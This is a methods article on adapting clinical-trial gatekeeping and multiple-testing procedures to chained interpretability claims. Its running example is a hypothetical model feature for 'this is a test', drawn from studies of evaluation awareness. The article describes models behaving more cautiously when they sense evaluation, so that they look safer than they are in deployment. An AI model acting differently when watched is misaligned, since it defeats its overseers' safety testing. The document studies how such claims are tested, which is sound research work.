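# Sequential gatekeeping designs for multi-stage claims about model internals

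## Multi-stage claims about model internals and the idea of gatekeeping

Gatekeeping is a way to test several hypotheses in a planned order, where each hypothesis is tested only if the earlier ones have passed. Statisticians developed it for clinical trials, where one study usually measures a drug's effect on several outcomes. Researchers who study language model internals face a comparable problem because they often make claims in stages: an internal feature exists, it causes a behavior, and the model can report it. The whole claim is a chain, each inference in it is a link, and a gate is the test a link must pass before testing continues.

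Some AI researchers already set pass thresholds in advance or screen their findings in stages. But no published study appears to have applied a formal gatekeeping procedure from clinical statistics to a whole chain of claims about model internals, so these procedures have no track record in this field yet.

### A running case

Suppose a team finds a feature inside a chat model that is strongly active when the model reads safety-test questions and mostly inactive when it reads ordinary requests. The team labels the feature "this is a test". When the team artificially raises the feature's activation, the model refuses borderline requests more often. When asked whether it is being tested, the model tends to answer yes on the prompts where the feature is active. The team then writes that the model represents being tested, that this representation makes it more cautious, and that the model can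 tell people about it.

That conclusion contains an existence link (the feature represents "this is a test"), a causal link (the feature changes how the model behaves) and a report link (the feature is what the model reports when asked). The claim matters in practice because a model that is more cautious when tested will look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Some evidence supports a behavioral effect of this sort. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 openly available models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%, so a sense of being tested is at best part of the explanation.

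### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Most interpretability work uses activations from the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel to which each layer adds its output.

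A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent something. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites many studies in which such directions mediate refusal, sentiment, truth and other things. The strength of such a feature is the scalar projection of the activation vector *x* onto *v*, a vector of length one in the feature's direction.

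Researchers find such directions mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on activations with known labels, such as "test prompt" and "ordinary prompt". A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that needs no labels. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with nearly all the weights at zero. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because models appear to store more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They choose a label for each direction after looking at the texts on which it is active, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these features as candidates that still need semantic and causal validation.

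An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction, replacing *x* with *x* + α*v*, where α here means the strength of the push. In ablation they remove the feature, and in patching they copy in a value from another run of the model. A self-report is the model's own statement about its internal state. Self-reports are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a model can often work out a plausible answer from the prompt alone.

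Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used all of these tools in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a real study close to the invented case. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested deployment or evaluation, and tried it on six open models. At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) A second language model then scored each response from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and this verbal score was below 0.19 in all six models.

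Steering activations toward the evaluation side, however, raised the verbal score by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered. The fourth gave irregular results and many empty responses. The direction could therefore influence what a model said about evaluation without predicting when the model would say it on unaltered prompts. The weak correlation should be read with caution, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and because the study counted spontaneous remarks rather than answers to a direct question. Still, Nayan and colleagues reached a similar view using other measures, finding that only one of 15 correlations between their tests of evaluation awareness was significant. Success on one link is therefore a poor guide to success on another, so each link needs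 its own test.

### What a significance test controls

These tests use standard vocabulary, which the US Food and Drug Administration sets out in its guidance to drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). A null hypothesis is the hypothesis that there is no effect. For the causal link, it is roughly that raising the feature leaves the refusal rate unchanged. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the team sees more refusals after raising the feature and computes a p-value of 0.03, a feature with no effect would produce a difference at least that large in about 3 of 100 repetitions of the study.

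The team rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than alpha, a threshold the team sets beforehand, usually at 0.05. Alpha is the probability of a false rejection that the team is willing to accept. Power is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on the size of the true effect and on how much data the team collects. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not establish that it is true, since the sample may have been too small, as the FDA points out.

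### How errors build up

Alpha covers one test, and a chain needs several. Suppose that all three null hypotheses in the running case are true: the feature represents nothing of the kind, changes nothing, and has no bearing on what the model reports. Suppose also that the three tests are independent and that each uses an alpha of 0.05. Each test then has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all three do so is 0.95³, or about 0.857, and the chance of at least one false finding is

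1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or 14.3%.

That is nearly three times the error rate the team thought it was accepting. The FDA gives a lower figure, about 7%, for three independent endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), because it counts only false findings in the drug's favor, each of which has a 2.5% chance. On the same count, ten endpoints give about 22%. Correlation between tests usually makes the inflation smaller, and tests within a chain may well be correlated because they often reuse the same model and prompts. Whatever the correlation, the total error rate for three tests at 0.05 cannot exceed 15%.

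Almost all of the 14.3% comes from cases in which exactly one test gives a false positive (13.5%). All three give false positives in only one of every 8,000 studies. A team that committed to claiming the whole chain or nothing would therefore have no inflation, and the FDA says the same of trials that must succeed on every primary endpoint. Inflation arises when the team is free to publish whichever link passed its test. It also arises within a single link, for example when researchers try a probe at every layer and report the best one. In its guidance, the FDA warns about the equivalent in trials, where investigators may analyze one outcome at several doses or time points.

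Statisticians express the combined risk in two main ways. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the hypotheses in a plan, which reached 14.3% above. The simplest way to control it is to divide alpha by the number of tests. With three tests at 0.05/3, or about 0.0167 each, the familywise rate falls to just under 5%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. It is a more forgiving standard and suits large screens. Nayan and colleagues, for instance, compared 37 models in pairs on how well they recognized evaluations, and 381 of the 666 differences remained significant after a correction of this type. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 19 of those 381 might be false on average. That is acceptable in a survey of many models, but less so in a three-link chain, where one false link is enough to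 invalidate the claim.

### When a later result props up an earlier link

Correcting for the number of tests does not stop a team from using a later result as evidence for an earlier link that failed its test. Suppose the team in the running case uses the stricter threshold on all three links. The existence test fails because, on new prompts, the feature does not reliably distinguish tests from ordinary requests. The causal test passes easily, with a p-value of 0.001. The team would be wrong to conclude that the feature represents being tested because raising it makes the model cautious, since they tested that link and did not establish it. A smaller alpha makes false rejections less likely, but this error can occur even when raising the feature really does change refusals.

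This mistake is easy to make with steering results because many different directions can produce the same change in behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in the open model GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Someone who had run only one of the two interventions could have taken the effect as confirmation of whichever label they started with. Even when the label is sound, steering may not show how the model normally works. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a published feature for unfamiliar names that strongly steers a model toward declining to answer. Raising or lowering the feature within the range of values it takes on natural prompts barely changed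 the behavior.

Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification", meaning that researchers can observe that an intervention changed something without having grounds to say why. Eight of the ten interpretability papers they audited fully or partly substituted a validation result for the assumptions that a causal claim requires. They picked the papers by hand and a single coder judged them, so the count shows that this substitution occurs in prominent work but is weak evidence of how common it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related error, in which researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about.

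The existence link for "this is a test" has run into this difficulty. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) noted that researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and casual chat, which differ in format as well as purpose because benchmarks use rigid templates such as multiple choice. Devbunova separated the two properties by rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark-style questions and by adding conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

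| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained with format and purpose separated |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was tracking the template. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect, so the formal style was not responsible. The right-hand column suggests that the model may also carry some information about purpose. That evidence is weaker because all the conversational test prompts were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and the retrained probe may have learned to recognize the dataset. The study also covers only one model.

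In a chain, the consequences extend beyond the existence link. Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to check how well models themselves classify evaluations, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, dropped from an AUROC of 0.644 to 0.491. If a model's answers and the team's feature both follow format, they will agree with each other. The report link would then appear to pass, and the agreement would seem to confirm that the feature means "this is a test", even though neither the answers nor the feature has much to do with testing.

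### Why trials put their endpoints in order

Both problems arose earlier in drug trials, and regulators responded by asking companies to put their endpoints in order. The FDA sorts endpoints into three families. Primary endpoints establish whether the drug works and are the basis for approval. Secondary endpoints support the primary result or show further clinically important effects. All other endpoints are exploratory and are used for research and generating hypotheses. They need no correction because companies generally do not base conclusions on them. The company has to specify the primary and secondary families, and their analyses, in advance.

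The families are also tested in sequence. Formal testing of the secondary endpoints begins once the trial has shown an effect on the primary ones, and the error rate must be controlled across both families together. The FDA cites a 1997 paper by O'Neill for this, who argued that a positive secondary result can be interpreted only after a successful primary one. One reason is that if the primary endpoint fails at the full 0.05, the trial has no alpha (its permitted rate of false positives) left for the secondary endpoints, so there is no guarantee about how often positive results on them are wrong. The rule also stops a company from searching a failed trial for something else to announce.

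The heart drug carvedilol shows both the drawback of the rule and why regulators keep it. Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* recounts that three of the four American trials in heart failure aimed to show that patients could exercise more, and all three missed that endpoint. Across the four trials' roughly 1,100 patients, 7.8% of the placebo group died against 3.2% of the carvedilol group, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. The investigators had not chosen mortality as a primary or secondary endpoint, and the first FDA advisory committee voted against the drug. A second committee backed it in 1997, and a later trial confirmed that carvedilol reduces deaths. Two other drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, had shown equally striking and unplanned reductions in mortality, but larger studies failed to confirm them. At the time of the first vote, nobody could tell from the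 mortality figures alone whether carvedilol's reduction would be confirmed.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

The order of endpoints in a trial mostly reflects clinical importance. The FDA adds practical considerations, such as how often an event is likely to occur, and *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, a review of the methodological literature, also reports that importance to clinicians or researchers should decide the hierarchy. These criteria leave room for choice, and *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects to hierarchical testing because, under a different order, an untested endpoint might have been significant and a significant one might have gone untested. The objection is fair for endpoints like survival and exercise tolerance in the carvedilol case, since either can improve without the other.

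The order of claims in a chain reflects what each one presupposes. "The 'this is a test' feature makes the model cautious" presupposes that the feature exists, so a team cannot sensibly put that claim first because it is the most exciting or the easiest to show. Some parts of the order are less strict. A model might report a feature that has no influence on its refusals, so the claim that the model can report the feature depends more on the claim that the feature exists than on the claim that it affects behavior.

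A failed gate therefore has different consequences in clinical trials and in research on model internals. When carvedilol missed its exercise endpoint, the claim about mortality was still meaningful, and its only problem was that its error rate was not controlled. If the existence link fails in the running case, the team may still have found a direction that changes refusals, and can report that. But it no longer has grounds for calling that direction "this is a test", so it also can't claim that the model reports it.

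## Writing the claim as an ordered list of hypotheses

Before testing a chain of hypotheses, a team has to say what result would count against each one. "The model represents being tested" is too vague for that, because a testable null hypothesis specifies the population of inputs, any intervention, the measured quantity, and the smallest effect worth claiming. Drug trials sometimes set a smallest effect too, and the FDA mentions vaccine trials, where the null hypothesis may cover every effect below the smallest clinically meaningful one.

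### Three null hypotheses for the running case

The table applies this to the "this is a test" feature. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own.

| | Existence link | Causal link | Report link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The feature represents "this is a test" | The feature makes the model more cautious | The model can report the feature |
| Inputs | New safety-test questions and ordinary requests, both in benchmark format and in free-form wording | New borderline requests with no sign of a test | New ordinary requests, each followed by "Is this a test?" |
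| Intervention | None | Raise the feature to a level it reaches on real test questions, and compare with an equal push in a random direction | Same as for the causal link |
| Measured quantity | *A*: how well the feature separates tests from ordinary requests (AUROC), in whichever format it does worse | *D*: refusal rate with the feature raised, minus the rate with the random push | *R*: share of "yes" answers with the feature raised, minus the share with the random push |
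| Null hypothesis | *A* ≤ 0.70 | *D* ≤ 5 percentage points | *R* ≤ 10 percentage points |

A vague version of the existence null would be "the feature's activation is unrelated to whether a prompt is a test". The team would reject this null even if the feature only tracked the multiple-choice template, as the standard probe did in Devbunova's study. The team can avoid this by crossing purpose with format, so that both tests and non-tests appear in each format. The prompts must also include the kind of test the claim is about. Devbunova ran the standard probe and the retrained one on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test safety, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A team that established its feature on school-style benchmark questions would therefore have no grounds for extending the claim to safety tests.

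The vague version also has no threshold. With enough prompts, a team could reject the null hypothesis "unrelated" for a feature with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Heidari and colleagues' probes exceeded 0.7 at their best layers, but the format and purpose of their prompts varied together, so requiring 0.70 within each format is a stricter standard. The team should also fix the layer and token position in advance. In Nemotron3-49B, one of Heidari and colleagues' models, the probe's last-token score was close to chance in all but the earliest layers, whereas the average score over all tokens also separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers.

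For the causal link, the repaired null is one-sided, so only an increase in refusals can lead the team to reject it. An effect in the wrong direction would also refute the vague null, "the feature has no effect on refusals". Nayan and colleagues steered a model with 8 billion parameters at several layers and shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Pushing toward "evaluation" made the model riskier and pushing toward "deployment" made it safer, which is the opposite of what the running case claims. The random push checks whether any disturbance of the same size raises refusals (in Nayan and colleagues' experiment, random controls had no effect). The cap on the feature's level keeps the test within the range the model uses on its own. Strong steering can produce empty or garbled responses, so the plan also needs a rule for them. Counting them as non-refusals is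 the cautious choice here.

For the report link, the null hypothesis "the model's answers are unrelated to the feature" is too vague, because a team could reject it just because the answers and the feature both depend on the prompt's wording. A better test keeps the wording fixed and changes only the feature. The two tests can give opposite results on the same model. In four of Heidari and colleagues' six models, the best correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote about evaluation was no higher than the best correlation for random directions, but steering along the probe's direction changed what most of the steered models wrote. Whether a model's answers agree with the probe also depends on the choice of prompts. After Nayan and colleagues rewrote their prompts, the models could no longer say which ones were evaluations, but a probe trained on the original format still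 separated evaluations from other prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A team can reject a well-written null and still overstate the result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to address this problem in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The hierarchy's three levels are association (whether A goes with B), intervention (whether changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (whether B would have been different in this particular case if A had been different). Evidence from one level cannot by itself answer a question on a higher level.

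Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. Suppose a layer's activations *h* predict whether the model refuses, *y*, so that

p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*).

This shows that researchers can decode refusal from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces refusals, because something in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. Now suppose researchers set the activations to a chosen value *h′* and the refusal rate changes:

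p(*y* | do(*h* = *h′*)) ≠ p(*y*).

The "do" marks a value that the researchers set rather than observed. This result shows control under the tested conditions. It does not establish whether the researchers have found the model's only refusal mechanism or whether the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt.

In the running case, rejecting the existence null supports a claim of association, that the feature carries information about whether a prompt is a test. Rejecting the causal and report nulls supports claims about interventions. None of these rejections supports "the model refused this request because it thought it was being tested", which is a counterfactual about a single prompt. The team would need to drop that sentence or write a separate hypothesis for it.

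Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers make this kind of leap. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each claim's method with the level of its wording. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5% had wording above the level of the evidence. The share fell to 47.0% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

That range is less certain than it looks. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight, but it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt. When seven language models classified the level of the wording, their agreement score was 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement), below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The paper also classifies the central word "encodes" inconsistently. Its annotation rules place the word at the counterfactual level,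 but its checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" at the level of association. Under the checklist, a probe result reported as "the model encodes X" would show no gap. Joshi and colleagues say the figure reflects unsettled vocabulary and should not count against the underlying findings.

The gap between validation and identification that Lin and Liu describe remains even when the level is right. Going from "this changed" to "this is the mechanism" requires identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the data. One such assumption for patching is that the patch does not activate another, normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu describe a study by Makelov and others in which patching the supposedly correct direction changed the behavior as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so either direction could have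 passed a test like the one for *D*.

Their ten-paper audit covered work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Eight of the papers substituted validation for identification, five outright and three in part, with caveats. The other two studied how validation methods fail. Six of the ten discussed their assumptions to some extent, but none had a section for them or ran a test that could have falsified them.

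Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Depending on how they resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 substituted validation for identification, and none was coded as having a section on assumptions. The last result is very weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where such a section would appear. The coders' agreement was also modest, at 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for disclosure of assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller audit searched the main texts, so it is better evidence on disclosure.

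Lin and Liu respond to three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they answer that papers can avoid the requirement by using descriptive language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they answer that researchers would only be stating what their interventions already assume. The third is that disclosure sections could become boilerplate. They accept this and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but this answer is the least convincing because it depends on reviewers doing extra work.

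Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others the more pragmatic position that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task carries over to new conditions only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task and fail elsewhere. The pragmatic position is reasonable for a team that only wants a way to change refusals, but a team that says the model refuses more because it represents being tested is making a claim about mechanism, and should list its assumptions beside the null hypothesis that depends on them.

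### Reasons for putting one link before another

Once the hypotheses are written, the team has to order them by how the claims relate to one another, not by when it discovered each one. A team that starts from an odd self-report and finds the feature months later may still need to test the feature first.

The strongest reason for an order is that the later claim presupposes the earlier one. Dmitrienko and Tamhane, in *Gatekeeping Procedures in Clinical Trials*, give the example of a diabetes trial comparing a new insulin formulation with the standard one. The trial tests non-inferiority (the new formulation is not worse by more than a set margin) before superiority, because the new formulation can't be superior without being non-inferior.

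In the running case, the label "this is a test" contains the presupposition, so the team should include the label in the causal claim and place that claim behind the existence gate. If the team also wants to confirm that this direction raises refusals, regardless of what the direction represents, it needs a separate hypothesis with its own share of alpha.

A weaker reason is that the earlier result is evidence for the later one. A feature that follows tests closely is a better candidate for influencing behavior than one that doesn't, and probing usually takes less work than steering, so it makes sense to probe first. This is a good reason to schedule the experiments in that order, but a poor reason to make steering conditional on the probing result. If Heidari and colleagues had required a clear correlation between the probe's score and the model's remarks before they steered, they would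 have stopped and missed the effect of steering.

The remaining reason for choosing an order is importance. A trial of the arthritis drug adalimumab, which Dmitrienko and Tamhane cite, tested symptoms first, then disease progression, then physical function. In oncology, they list overall survival ahead of progression-free survival (the time before a cancer worsens) as a common order, while the FDA describes trials that put progression-free survival first because an effect on it is easier to show. In the running case, ordering by importance would put the causal link first, because it bears on safety tests. The team would then test what the feature does before establishing that its name is accurate.

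A team can control the error rate with any order it fixes in advance, whatever its reason for choosing that order. A gate is necessary only when the later claim presupposes the earlier one and would be meaningless without it. When each claim could stand alone, a gate based on importance is legitimate if the team accepts that a failure early in the list will prevent it from making the claims further down. A gate based on evidence is hard to defend unless the evidence is very strong.

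### Two hard cases

Some features are named for what they do. Suppose the team had searched for any direction that raises refusals and named the result "caution". The causal test would then establish that the feature exists, and no separate existence test could come before it. The claim that the feature is active on safety tests would come second. Joshi and colleagues compare such properties to magnetism, because a magnetized iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetized one, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

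A label like "believes it is being tested" is harder, because people may define such a state by both its causes and its effects. A direction that tracks testing but has no effects then meets only half the definition. The existence claim requires rejecting both the existence null and the causal null, with neither taking priority. The inconsistent treatment of "encodes" in Joshi and colleagues' paper suggests that researchers have not agreed on whether representing something includes having effects. The team has to state its definition in the plan, because after a failed causal test it will be strongly tempted to adopt the weaker one, which doesn't require effects.

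In the other case, the state affects only reports, so the report claim is true and the causal claim is false. If the team had placed the causal gate before the report gate, it would never have tested the report claim. Heidari and colleagues' steering results are compatible with such a state, since what a model writes about evaluation can change without changing what it agrees to do.

The right order depends on how the claim is worded. "The model can report the state that makes it cautious" presupposes the causal link, so the hypotheses should be tested in the order existence, cause, report. "The model can report that it represents being tested" presupposes only the existence link, so the causal and report links should branch from it side by side. Branching can raise the chance of a false claim, as Dmitrienko and Tamhane show by adding a third comparison to the diabetes trial. The same argument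 applies here. Suppose the feature exists and the existence test is almost certain to pass, but the causal and report nulls are both true. The team then has two chances to make a false claim. If the two tests are independent and each uses an alpha of 0.05, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Splitting alpha so that each branch gets 0.025 reduces that chance to at most 5%.

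### Claiming the whole chain or nothing

A team that will publish only the complete chain can use a simpler rule, the intersection–union test. The team tests every link at full alpha and claims the chain only if all pass. The name reflects the set theory behind the test, in which the claim is the intersection of the three links (all hold) and its null hypothesis is the union of the three link nulls (at least one is true). Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, call such rules all-or-none procedures and mention a list of more than 15 examples from medicine, including trials in migraine and Alzheimer's disease.

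The proof that the error is at most alpha is short. Let *p*ₑ, *p*꜀ and *p*ᵣ be the p-values for the existence, causal and report links. Suppose the chain is false because the report null is true. The team claims the chain only when all three p-values are at most α, and this cannot happen more often than *p*ᵣ alone is at most α. So

P(*p*ₑ ≤ α and *p*꜀ ≤ α and *p*ᵣ ≤ α) ≤ P(*p*ᵣ ≤ α) ≤ α.

The same argument works whichever link is false, and it still works if more than one is. It doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is useful when all three involve the same model and feature. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains intuitively that the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the union null wrongly. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves the same result for experiments that compare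 two versions of a product on several measures.

Dividing alpha by three would therefore be a mistake for this team. It would lower the limit on error to about 1.7%, which is stricter than the team intended, and make true chains harder to detect. Power is already low because every link must pass its test. The FDA calculates that two independent endpoints with 80% power each give only 64% power to succeed on both; three such links would give 0.8³, or about 51%.

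Some statisticians would compensate by raising alpha for each test, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* allows. The FDA rejects this for drug trials, even at 0.06 or 0.07, because it weakens the evidence for each endpoint. The FDA's position is also better for chains. If the feature is real and strongly affects refusals, but the report link is false, the existence and causal tests will nearly always pass. The chance of wrongly claiming the whole chain is then almost exactly the alpha of the report test, or about 7% at an alpha of 0.07. A higher alpha would do little harm when several links are false, because the chance that all of them pass by accident is usually tiny, but a chain with only one false link is a realistic danger.

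The test is also useful inside a single gate. In an Alzheimer's trial that Dmitrienko and Tamhane describe, the drug had to improve both a cognitive score and a clinician's overall rating before the secondary endpoints could be tested. The p-values were 0.023 and 0.018, so both were significant at 0.05 and the gate opened. The existence null in the running case works the same way, because the feature must exceed 0.70 both in benchmark format and in free-form wording.

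The guarantee covers only the claim that the whole chain holds. If the existence and causal links pass but the report link fails, a team following this rule can claim nothing. Few teams would leave two apparently good results unpublished, but if a team publishes whichever links passed, the familywise error rate can rise back to the 14.3% calculated for three independent tests. Gatekeeping is for teams that want the option of partial claims. In its simplest form, a fixed-sequence test, the team tests the links in order, each at full alpha, and stops at the first failure. The team can claim the whole chain in exactly the same cases as with the intersection–union test, when all three p-values are at most 0.05, but if a link fails, it can still claim the links that passed before it.

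## Testing a single chain in a fixed order

In a fixed-sequence test, the team writes down the order of its null hypotheses and sets alpha, here 0.05, before looking at the data. It then tests them in that order, rejecting each null if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Testing stops at the first p-value above 0.05, and the team cannot make the corresponding claim or any later one. The examples below use the order existence, cause, report.

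The stopping rule keeps the error rate at 5% even though each of the three tests uses the full 0.05. Without the rule, three independent tests at that level would have the 14.3% error rate calculated earlier.

### Why every test can use the full alpha

Grandhi, Guo and Romano (2015), in *Control of Directional Errors in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, give the standard proof in a few lines. Suppose at least one null hypothesis is true, since otherwise no false rejection is possible. Go down the list and call the first true null *H*_f, with p-value *p*_f. Every null before *H*_f is false, so rejecting it is correct. The team reaches the nulls after *H*_f only if it rejects *H*_f. It therefore cannot make any false rejection without falsely rejecting *H*_f, and

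P(at least one false rejection) ≤ P(*p*_f ≤ α) ≤ α.

Suppose the "this is a test" feature exists but has no effect on refusals, and the model cannot report it. The causal null is then the first true null in the chain. The team tests the report null only if it has already wrongly rejected the causal null, so falsely rejecting the report null adds another error to that study but does not increase the number of studies with at least one error.

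The proof uses only one p-value, so it holds however the tests are correlated, as does the proof for the intersection–union test. It also holds for a chain of any length. With ten links, a fixed-sequence test still uses an alpha of 0.05 for each test, whereas dividing alpha equally would leave 0.005.

The order must not depend on the results. If the team ranked its hypotheses by p-value and tested them in that order, it would always start with the smallest p-value, and the error rate for three independent true nulls would return to 14.3%.

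Ordered testing is also useful outside drug trials. Rosenbaum (2008), in *Testing hypotheses in order*, applied it to an observational study with two control groups and showed that the treated group was further from each control group than the control groups were from each other. A steering experiment with two kinds of control, such as random directions and directions for unrelated concepts, could use the same approach.

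The guarantee can fail if the team runs two-sided tests and then claims a direction. Suppose the feature raises refusals by a tiny amount. Rejecting the null hypothesis of "no effect" is then correct, but the data may by chance point the other way, and the team would report a decrease. Statisticians call this a type 3 error, and its probability can be as high as α/2. It can occur at a link before *H*_f, where the proof assumes that every rejection is correct.

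Grandhi and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, covering both kinds of error requires halving the threshold at each step after the first, which gives 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 for three links. They also prove that every test can use the full alpha when the test statistics are independent and follow one of many common distributions, including the normal, but independence is hard to assume when the tests are run on the same model. The running case avoids the problem because its nulls are one-sided. A team that wants the option of reporting either an increase or a decrease in refusals has to plan for the stricter thresholds.

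### Comparison with Bonferroni and Holm

The usual alternatives don't require the tests to be ordered in advance. The Bonferroni method divides alpha equally, as described earlier, which gives each of three tests a threshold of about 0.0167. The Holm procedure starts at the same threshold but raises it after each success. As the FDA describes it, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/3, the next with α/2 and the largest with α, stopping at the first failure.

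Holm controls the familywise error rate under any correlation, for a reason similar to the fixed-sequence proof. Suppose two of three nulls are true. Before reaching a true null, the analyst can have rejected at most the one false null, so the smaller of the two true nulls' p-values faces a threshold of at most 0.025. Each true null has at most a 0.025 chance of a p-value that small, so the chance of rejecting either is at most 0.05. The testing order can therefore depend on the data, but the thresholds at the start have to be smaller.

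Suppose the p-values for existence, cause and report are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041. All are below 0.05, so a team using a fixed sequence claims the whole chain. With Bonferroni, only the existence link passes. Holm gives the same result, because 0.012 is below 0.0167 but 0.030 is above 0.025. The FDA describes the Hochberg procedure, which starts from the largest p-value and would reject all three nulls here. However, it may not control the familywise error rate when tests are negatively correlated.

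Now suppose the p-values for the existence, causal and report tests are 0.08, 0.001 and 0.004. The existence test fails, so a team using a fixed sequence can claim nothing, however small the other p-values are. With Bonferroni or Holm, the team rejects the causal and report nulls. A fixed sequence is more powerful when the early links are strong, but Holm is more powerful when an early link is weak and the later ones are strong.

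The team must choose between the fixed sequence and Holm in advance. Suppose it plans a fixed sequence but switches to Holm whenever the existence test fails. If all three nulls are true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.033, or about 8.1%. Each procedure alone keeps this chance at or below 5%, but that guarantee is lost if the team can pick whichever gives the better result.

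### The fallback procedure

The fallback procedure keeps the fixed order but lets testing continue after a test fails to reject its null. Wiens described it in *A fixed sequence Bonferroni procedure for testing multiple endpoints* (2003). The team divides alpha among the hypotheses in advance, for example 0.025 for existence and 0.0125 each for cause and report. If the team rejects a null, it adds the level it used for that test to the starting level of the next one; otherwise, the next test has only its own starting level.

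With p-values of 0.08, 0.001 and 0.004, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The existence p-value of 0.08 is above 0.025, so the test fails and its alpha is lost.
2. The causal p-value of 0.001 is below 0.0125, so the team rejects the causal null and passes 0.0125 on.
3. The report test now has 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.025. Its p-value of 0.004 is below that, so the team rejects the report null too.

The error rate stays at 5% because the team cannot use the same alpha on two true nulls. If all three nulls are true, the chances that the first false rejection occurs at the first, second or third test are at most 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.0125, which sum to 0.05. If the feature exists but the other two nulls are true, the causal test has an alpha of at most 0.0375. If the team correctly fails to reject the causal null, that alpha does not carry over and the report test has only 0.0125, so the total is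 again 0.05.

Wiens and Dmitrienko (2005), in *The Fallback Procedure for Evaluating a Single Family of Hypotheses*, prove this for any number of hypotheses by showing that the procedure is a form of closed testing. In closed testing, the team rejects a null only if it can also reject every joint hypothesis that contains it. To reject the causal null, for instance, it must also reject "the existence and causal nulls are both true", "the causal and report nulls are both true" and "all three are true". Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, note that Holm and fallback belong to a wider family of procedures that pass alpha along the arrows of a graph and can also pass it between several features.

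A fixed sequence is the special case of the fallback procedure with starting levels of 0.05, 0 and 0. Reserving some alpha for later links makes the early tests harder to pass, as a third set of p-values shows.

| p-values (existence, cause, report) | Fixed sequence | Bonferroni | Holm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 | All three | Existence | Existence | All three |
| 0.08, 0.001, 0.004 | None | Cause and report | Cause and report | Cause and report |
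| 0.040, 0.030, 0.041 | All three | None | None | None |

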